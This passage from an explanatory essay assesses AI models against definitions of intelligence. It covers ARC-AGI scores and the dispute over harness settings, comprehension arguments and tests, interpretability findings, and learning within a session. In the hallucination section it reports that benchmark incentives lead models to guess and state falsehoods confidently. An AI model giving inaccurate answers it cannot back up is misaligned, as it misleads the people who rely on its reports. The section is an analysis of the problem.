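| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Still grids | 55.5% (best competition entry, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Still grids that combine rules | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | 0.5% (best leading model, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

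The 2024 and 2025 competitions limited how much computing power an entry could use, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. The 2025 winner solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the top score.

The test puzzles were hidden, so the models must have solved many that they had never seen, which supports the view that they became better at finding rules. But o3 fell from the level of a good human solver to 3% when the puzzles became more complex, and leading models started again near zero when the still grids became games. If the models had acquired a general ability to abstract, more of it should have carried over. The early scores on each test version may therefore measure abstraction better than the later ones, which come after developers have had time to train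 models on the format.

### Games without instructions

Players of an ARC-AGI-3 game see a moving grid of 64 by 64 squares and have to discover even what the controls do. In later levels, they have to combine what they learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games that only the organisers run, and 55 games reserved for competitions.

To score each completed level, the organisers divide a typical human player's number of actions by the model's and square the result. In the example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, so the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that took twice as many actions as the person would score 25%. The maximum for a level is 115%, and later levels count for more.

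A model that scores 30% may therefore have completed more than 30% of the games, but inefficiently. ARC Prize states that people can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. This is because an individual player may give up or take many more actions than the typical person who finishes.

Counting actions measures the experience in Chollet's formula but not the prior knowledge, which the organisers try to control by inventing new games. That control is imperfect because 25 games are public and developers can build similar ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, about four times the previous record. The Decoder considered targeted training a plausible reason for the increase, which Anthropic hadn't explained.

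The games also test more than abstraction. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal among the abilities they require. Visual perception matters too. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports rewriting five public games as short strings of text, with the logic kept as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of the text versions, while models of its generation scored almost nothing on the official games. The rewriting lost some of the spatial logic, so the text games may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that some models failed because they couldn't interpret the grid, rather than because they couldn't infer a rule.

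### The dispute over the harness

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected to the simple, tool-free harness used in ARC Prize's official tests. Its models reason privately before each action, and the harness deleted that reasoning right after the action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

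OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because its products work that way. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but told The Decoder that he would accept the differences if companies clearly reported the settings and the cost.

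ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
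| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, but those figures come from different harnesses, as The Next Web explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

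The Provider Adapter tells the model nothing about the games. In contrast, a harness that ARC Prize listed in April on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had "maximum human intelligence" built in and scored 95.3% on the public games. Like the bought skill in Chollet's argument, that score reflects the ability of the people who wrote the harness. Astra had to discover the rules itself under both official harnesses, and the Provider Adapter mainly helped it retain what it had discovered. Human players also remember why they made their last move, so 99.9% is a reasonable measure of how well Astra finds and uses a rule when it remembers its earlier reasoning.

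The lower figure also measures how well Astra chose what to record, because under the Standard harness it could take notes but had to predict which discoveries would matter later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage this, and Astra often did. Its notes used a compact shorthand it had invented for the objects, controls and plans in a game, but they evidently left out some of what it needed. Keeping hidden reasoning can't explain the whole difference between the two scores, because Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little of it to keep. Compaction probably explains much of the gain at that setting.

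With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's organisation had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games. Astra therefore learned these games more efficiently than people, as measured by experience.

It was much less cost-efficient. The best run under the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, and the best under the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Chollet's formula doesn't include cost, though he mentioned that a measure of efficiency could also include computing and energy.

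ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but didn't claim it was AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite endings and a small world, and the organisation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its co-founder Mike Knoop considers invention the main remaining gap, and Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it.

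### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can produce the right grid from the wrong rule, as Claude did with the middle square. To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to state their rule as well as their answer for all 480 ConceptARC test grids. They compared the results with answers that people had given for the earlier study. The table shows the share of correct grids on the first attempt, with a medium amount of reasoning for the models:

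| Solver | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| People | Not tested | 73% | Not tested |

The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. An "intended" rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an "unintended" rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule didn't fit them. When the models read the grids as text and could run Python, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with unintended or incorrect rules. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The models' rules referred to cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and to objects and shapes less often.

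A stated rule might not be the one the model used, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid matched its stated rule, including when both were wrong. The human figure is less certain. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, so the true share of unintended or incorrect rules could in principle be as high as 26%, almost the same as o3's. Those unclassified rules were probably not all bad, but the gap between people and o3 may be smaller than it looks.

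The comparison also favours people because they saw coloured pictures, while the models saw digits. A person given only the digits might start sorting them too. Nobody has tested this, but Beger and colleagues accept that it is possible. They reply that other researchers used the same digits when they credited models with humanlike abstraction, so the shortcuts undermine that claim even if people would use them too.

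An unintended rule fits the examples but can fail on a new case. In the puzzle above, the rule about rare digits fails when the middle colour isn't also the middle number. A model that sorted the digits would also change its answer if someone renumbered the colours, even though the picture would be the same.

With images, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models found the right abstraction, because the models sometimes found it but failed to apply it. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids but drew only 29% correctly, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but drew only 6% correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid.

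All three models date from 2025. Later models may use fewer shortcuts, but a higher score alone can't show that. *PotARCin* (2026), a benchmark by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, treats the rule of each puzzle as a small skill and tests it in five ways, one of which is producing the output grid. For example, a model that understands a rule should also be able to define it.

Another check is to give the solver more than one new case. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts, each puzzle with three examples and ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It did well when the rule depended on position, scoring 83% on finding a centre, and badly when it had to compare or count things, scoring 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting.

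A model that fails one grid out of ten may have made a slip, whereas solving only one suggests that its rule works only sometimes. A solver who knew every rule and drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would complete all ten grids in about 35% of the puzzles. The 23% therefore reflects mistakes in execution as well as poor abstraction. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, so the strongest commercial models may be more consistent.

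The same study illustrates Chollet's point that enough training data can produce skill at a task without general ability. The researchers trained a small network, with about 18 million weights, only on examples from these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, far more than any of the large models. However, the network could only solve these puzzles, and it had seen eight times as many examples of them as the large models had.

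Mondorf and colleagues also looked for abstractions inside Qwen3.5-27B. They recorded its internal activity after it had read a puzzle's examples, and checked whether puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity. In 73% of comparisons, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation, against 50% expected by chance. The figure hardly fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the model seems to group puzzles by operation and not just by appearance. The researchers didn't alter the activity to see if the answers changed, as the team at Anthropic did with Claude's rhymes, so it is unknown whether the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

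## Comprehension

The next item on Gottfredson's list is the ability to "comprehend complex ideas". She was writing about people, who usually show that they have understood something by answering questions about it. When people argue about whether a machine understands, they often mean different things by the word. Suppose a model reads: "Ana left her keys in the car, and her husband has driven it to his office." It could comprehend this in three senses:

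- **Robust answering** means getting the answer right however someone puts the question. The model should know where the keys are whether the question is "Where are Ana's keys?" or "Can Ana lock the house?", and it should still manage if the keys become a scarf.
- **A situation model** is an internal record of who and what is where, which the system updates as the story goes on. The story never states that the keys are at the office, but a reader who tracks the car can work it out.
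- **Grounding** is a connection between words and the things they stand for, like the one that lets Ana pick her keys out of a bowl.

A behavioural test can check robust answering directly if the questions vary enough. It gives only indirect evidence of a situation model, because a large enough store of remembered answers could produce the same replies, so researchers also look inside the network. Photographs can test whether a system recognises keys. But if grounding requires the word "keys" to mean something to the system itself, conversation cannot show whether the system has it, because every reply consists only of more words.

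Burnell and colleagues would require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person reading it. By a similar standard, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 two of the three marks for reading comprehension and GPT-5 all three. According to two well-known arguments, marks like these do not show understanding.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the first in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. One can set it out like this:

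1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and his written answers are as good as a native speaker's.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the man lacks.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

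Critics who make the best-known objection, the systems reply, accept that the man doesn't understand but reject step 3. In their view, he corresponds to the computer's processor, which is only one part of the machine. Any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, instructions and notes, just as a person can understand Chinese although no single brain cell does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and Searle held that he still wouldn't understand a word. The systems reply's defenders say this begs the question, because a process running in the man's head might understand things that he doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether the man's report of his own understanding settles what the process understands. Intuition is a poor guide to this case, since nobody could memorise a program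 with billions of numbers.

In step 1, Searle assumes that the program answers perfectly, so no benchmark score can count for or against his conclusion. The conclusion applies to GPT-4 and to any better program.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who both study language with computers, made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020):

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form (the sounds or marks) and something outside language, namely what the speaker wants to communicate.
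2. A language model trained only on text receives only form.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

They supported step 3 with a story. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never encountered the things these words refer to.

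Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that their impostor, the octopus, will eventually fail a test. Modern models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but this doesn't refute the argument, because their training text contains a great deal about both, while the octopus had overheard only two islanders.

A better reply is that text carries more information about the world than step 3 allows. Someone who had never seen a country could draw an accurate map of its towns from the distances between them, though the map might be rotated or mirrored. They still couldn't point to any of the towns. In the same way, text could give a model the structure of a situation without connecting its words to real things. The reply makes situation models plausible but doesn't settle whether the words are grounded.

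Step 2 is also out of date for the leading models, which train on images as well as text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form. Searle had rejected this idea in 1980, arguing that signals from a robot's camera would only be more symbols for the man in the room to match.

### Why pronoun puzzles stopped being informative

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of understanding that looked hard to cheat, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the solver has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so the designers expected only a solver who knew how objects fit into containers to get both right.

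By 2019 the best language models scored about 90% on the standard set of 273 puzzles. One reason was that some puzzles could be solved by word association. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a model can pick the right answer just because "predators" appears more often near "lions" than near "zebras". Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) therefore wrote *WinoGrande*, with about 44,000 problems, and used a program to filter out those that could be solved this way. People scored 94% and the best models of the time between 59% and 79%. In 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4.

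The puzzles no longer separate strong models from one another or from people, and many have been online for years, so models have probably seen them in training. Other tests have also become too easy. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a benchmark as solved once any model reached 80%, and found that most solved benchmarks tested reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics, or common sense and logic. A high score on an old reading test is now weak evidence that a model answers robustly, and researchers learn more by altering the questions.

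### What the characters believe

Stories about mistaken beliefs test whether a reader can keep track of what each character knows. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know about the move. Most children predict this correctly from about age four.

Michal Kosinski gave stories of this kind to language models. In the February 2023 version of his study, the first, a late GPT-3 model solved 93% of them. He then added matching stories in which the character knows the truth, for instance because she watched the move, and reversed versions of every story. A model had to get all eight versions right to solve a task. In the final study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), the same GPT-3 model solved 20% of the 40 tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds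 in earlier research.

Tomer Ullman's 2023 paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* showed that small changes to a story could easily make GPT-3 answer wrongly. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a person who can't see inside will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3 still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. He argued that one such failure should outweigh many successes on standard stories, because those stories may have been in the model's training data.

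*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them on tests of false beliefs, hints and irony. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, as when a visitor insults curtains without knowing her host has just bought them. GPT-4 usually said the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. It had drawn the inference but wouldn't commit to it, so its lower score came from caution rather than poor comprehension.

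The best-known stories, like the pronoun puzzles, are no longer useful tests for newer models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude made no mistakes on the Sally and Anne stories. The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations. Claude scored 71% when it reasoned first and 50% when it didn't, and GPT-5 scored 68%.

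Most of the lost marks came from two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. All the models chose the chest, and Claude, in its reasoning, called the story "a classic false belief task". The researchers suggest that the models failed because the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. This is possible, but the story also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and many people might choose the chest too, though the researchers didn't test any.

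Another set of results in the same paper, which came from earlier work by Kim and colleagues (2025), is more revealing. It covers stories similar to Sally and Anne in new wording, and separates characters who are mistaken from characters who know the truth:

| Model | Correct when the character is mistaken | Correct when the character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
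| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |

If every character in the test had been mistaken, o1-preview would have had a perfect score. But it tended to treat characters as mistaken whether they were or not, which is also the error in the flower story. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new kind of ability. The o1-preview results suggest that reasoning can also make a model apply the wrong template more consistently.

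### Defining a concept and using it

When a student correctly defines a haiku, a teacher usually assumes that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) whether the same assumption is safe for models. They named failures of this assumption after Potemkin villages, fake façades built to impress visitors.

Their formal account treats any way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that sorts examples into valid and invalid, and calls the correct function *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. A model has Potemkin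 understanding if *f* agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone set but differs somewhere else. This can happen if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, which would explain why Melanie Mitchell distrusts models' exam results.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks: producing an example that met certain conditions and editing one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

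The paper also gives a failure rate of 55% for judging whether something is an example of the concept. The models got about 28% of these judgements wrong, but the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 100%. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected to the doubling and halved all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only the rate for these yes-or-no judgements.

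The post's other main objection is stronger. The argument depends on people not having this gap between defining a concept and using it, but the study included no people. Many pupils can recite the definition of a sonnet but couldn't write one. The post's author still doubted that people would fail as often as the models, and that seems right for the yes-or-no judgements.

A second experiment checks whether a model agrees with itself, so it needs no human comparison. The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. Greater consistency didn't always bring greater skill. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason first, failed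 36%.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages don't describe the models of 2026. GPT-5 showed a milder form of the problem when it judged syllogisms correctly but then produced wrong diagrams for them.

### A board inside a network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system has a situation model, so Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one inside a network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they trained a small GPT-style network on the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", and learned to predict the next one. The lists included no description of the 64-square board or the rule that discs change colour during play. After training on millions of randomly generated games, almost every move the network predicted was legal.

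The researchers then trained a second, smaller program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe's error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a probe trained the same way on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from what the network had learned.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing its internal activity to represent a different board, for example one with a disc's colour reversed. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when that board couldn't occur in a real game, so it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

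This is good evidence against the view that predicting sequences can never produce more than surface statistics. It is much weaker evidence about language, because the moves in Othello determine the board completely, whereas a story leaves most of its situation unstated and may contain errors. Good predictions also don't guarantee a good internal model. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always chose legal turns, but the street map implied by their choices included streets that don't exist. The Othello network also had no grounding, since nothing connected its "D3" to a real board.

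### Unspoken words inside Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a related finding in full-sized language models. The researchers searched for concepts that a model uses but doesn't write down. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say that word later, averaging over a thousand texts.

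Researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the network, though the word was in neither the phrase nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

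The "spider" pattern might have contained the number 8, in which case the model wouldn't have used the animal as a step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. The animal swap had to happen earlier in the network's computation than the answer swap to take effect, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then looked up how many legs it has.

The model could also use one concept for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as one would expect if the model had a single idea of France and not just memorised sentences about it. The result was less reliable in wider tests, where the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

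Another experiment may help to explain how a model can define a concept and then misuse it. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The activity that controls what Claude reports about a text can therefore differ from the activity that controls what it does with the text. The experiment didn't test rhyme schemes, but if the same holds for them, a model could define one correctly and still fail to follow it in a poem.

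These results show that Claude combines facts through concepts it hasn't written down. Most of the questions were about fixed facts, such as the number of a spider's legs, so the results don't show that Claude keeps a complete, up-to-date record of a long story. The method finds only concepts that match a single piece of text in the vocabulary, so it misses many others. Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns to information people can consciously report, but take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

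### Confident false statements

Whether a model that invents a court case or a quotation has a comprehension problem depends on what information it had. If it reads a document that gives a battery's warranty as two years and answers "three years", it has failed to comprehend the text. If it gives the wrong birthday for a minor politician, it may have understood the question but not known the answer.

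Many invented facts are of the second kind, and they depend partly on how willing a model is to guess. OpenAI illustrated this in 2025 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but one gave almost three times as many false ones. OpenAI argues that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so training models to score well on them encourages guessing, as multiple-choice exams do with students.

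Newer models still invent details when a task calls for ones they don't have. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 a template and a quotation for each day, and had them write diary entries about a real person's life. When the researchers checked the 120 entries against records of that life, every entry failed and no scene could be confirmed. The models had no access to those records, so the result doesn't measure their general error rate. A human ghostwriter would also have had to invent the scenes, but a careful one would ask for the facts first.

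A model's false statements matter most for comprehension when the question itself rests on a false premise. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest asking how Napoleon won his South African campaign, though he never fought there. A reader who connects the question to what they know about Napoleon will object to it. A model that describes the campaign has failed to check the question against its own knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for avoiding invented facts.

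### Which senses the models meet

GPT-4 answered questions about short, ordinary texts robustly. It interpreted pronouns nearly as well as people did and matched human performance on standard stories about false beliefs, but it failed a quarter of Kosinski's tasks when it had to answer every version of a story correctly. The leading models of 2026 can read far longer documents. Their robustness to altered stories is harder to judge because the most careful published tests used models from 2025 or earlier and often had no human comparison.

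The evidence that GPT-4 has situation models is indirect, because OpenAI hasn't released its weights for others to examine. There is direct evidence that Claude has parts of a situation model, because unstated concepts inside it affect its answers. It is unknown whether these parts add up to a reliable record of a complicated situation.

Whether large models have grounding depends on the definition. The GPT-4 that Microsoft tested had learned from text and could at best describe keys. Current models can also find keys in a photograph, which partly meets the practical definition. Searle's definition requires something that no answer could demonstrate, so no test can show whether a model meets it.

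## Learning within a session and through stored notes

The remaining item on Gottfredson's list is learning. GPT-4 could learn the Microsoft team's invented programming interface within a session but couldn't retain it for the next. People who ask whether a model can learn "in real time" may therefore be asking about speed (whether it learns while in use) or permanence (whether it keeps what it has learned). *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) requires both for continual learning, so a system must learn from little new experience while it operates and retain what it learns.

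A language model can acquire something new by four routes:

| Route | What changes | Does it learn during use? | Does the learning outlast the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Weights | No | Yes |
| In-context learning | Context window | Yes | No |
| Stored notes | Files or a database outside the model | Yes | Yes, if the harness loads the right note |
| Training after release | Weights | Only if training runs alongside use | Yes, unless later training erases it |

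Suppose a shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60. A model trained before the change will answer 30. If a clerk types the new rule into a conversation, the model will answer 60 until that conversation ends. If the harness saves the rule as a note, the model can use it in later conversations too. If the developer trains the model on the new rule, its weights will change so that it tends to answer 60 without a note.

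### How a model learns a word it has never seen

Suppose a user writes that a "plindrake" is an umbrella big enough for two, and asks what Tom and Asha should take on a wet walk. The model answers "a plindrake". It has to write the word in pieces, such as "plin" and then "drake", but nothing in its training made "drake" likely after "plin".

The model can still do it because of attention heads, parts of the network that let the computation at one point in a text draw on earlier points. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) how two heads can work together:

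1. As the model reads the definition, a head in an early layer of the network attaches to each piece of text a record of the piece before it. "Drake" now carries the record "came after plin".
2. When the model has just written "plin" in its answer, a head in a later layer searches the earlier text for a piece whose record matches. This is the induction head, and it finds "drake".
3. The induction head makes "drake" more probable as the next piece.

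The weights don't change during a session. The network learned a general procedure during training for finding what followed a word the last time it appeared, and the context window supplies the word to which the network applies this procedure.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th piece of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The improvement appeared suddenly, early in training, during the same short period in which induction heads formed. Single-layer networks never showed this jump, and they can't form induction heads because the two steps need two layers. In small networks, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

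Copying "drake" doesn't explain how the model infers that a plindrake is useful in the rain. Some induction heads also match pieces that are merely similar, such as the same word in two languages, which is closer to matching by meaning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt disabled different heads in 12 language models. To learn a task from a few examples, the models, especially the larger ones, relied mainly on another kind of head, whose activity represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Many of these heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, so simple copying may be a step toward learning tasks from examples.

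### A language from one grammar book

Tanzer and colleagues tried something much larger than a word in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model can't have learned much of it in training. The researchers gave models material from a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored new translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters they shared with a correct one. One person learned Kalamang from the same materials for comparison:

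| Direction | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google put learning materials for the Kalamang language into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested whether Gemini had applied the book's grammar rules by separating the explanations from the translated example sentences. Almost all the improvement came from the examples. A small conventional translation model did about as well after training on the sentences.

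The models still learned to translate an unfamiliar language within one session, but they learned mostly from example sentences paired with translations. Explanations such as "the verb comes last" helped little. Learning from examples in this way is a narrower skill than learning from a textbook. The person may have relied on the examples too, and the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 may make better use of explanations than the models in these studies did.

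### Where learning within a session breaks down

Feedback is harder to learn from than examples because it doesn't show the right answer. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for the card-sorting test. All the feedback stays in the context window, so GPT-5 didn't need long-term memory to succeed. It may still have adapted, but too slowly to pass. GPT-6 Astra's success at discovering the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that newer models are much better at this kind of learning.

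Models can also become less accurate as the context window fills with text. Many tests of long contexts are made easier because the question shares words with the sentence that answers it. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes that clue. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly with short texts, but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Of the 13 models tested, 11 lost more than half their accuracy at that length, although their developers advertised context windows at least four times as long.

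More context isn't always better, even for newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is a 2026 benchmark in which models play a long board game, and the harness replaces the history with a summary whenever it grows too long. Epoch compared summarising at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier summaries, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

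One possible cause is that developers train models mostly on texts shorter than those they later let users enter. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this mismatch may reduce performance.

### How stored notes work

To carry something into the next session without changing the weights, a harness has to store it as text and bring it back later. *MRFoundry* (2026) describes a detailed version for research on MRI scans:

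1. During a project, the agent (the model working through its harness) records each run, including its commands, its results and its failed attempts.
2. It writes reusable lessons. Each states an observation, the evidence for it, where it applies and when someone should check it again.
3. In a later session, the agent reads an index of the lessons and selects those that look relevant.
4. It checks that they fit the current data and software before using them. If new evidence conflicts with a lesson, the agent can narrow or replace it.

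A project can also keep standing instructions in a file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads into the context window. Other systems automatically search a database and load the few notes that best match the current request. In every case, the model learns from the notes as it does from anything else in its context window, so this is in-context learning with a way to store and retrieve text.

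By 2023, researchers had shown that stored notes could help an agent improve over time. *CLIN* (2023) tested an agent in ScienceWorld, a virtual world with tasks such as growing a plant. Notes from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points, and updating the notes during further attempts added 7 more. Notes can also become more sophisticated. In Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, an agent that browsed websites began with reminders such as "Look for page links" and later wrote strategies for checking its results against the filters on a page.

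Some systems store a procedure as a program that the agent can run again, so it doesn't have to work out the steps a second time. This is riskier than storing written advice, because a bad program directly carries out harmful or mistaken actions when run. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research showing that a stored procedure can look harmless when inspected and do damage only in combination with what the system has accumulated since.

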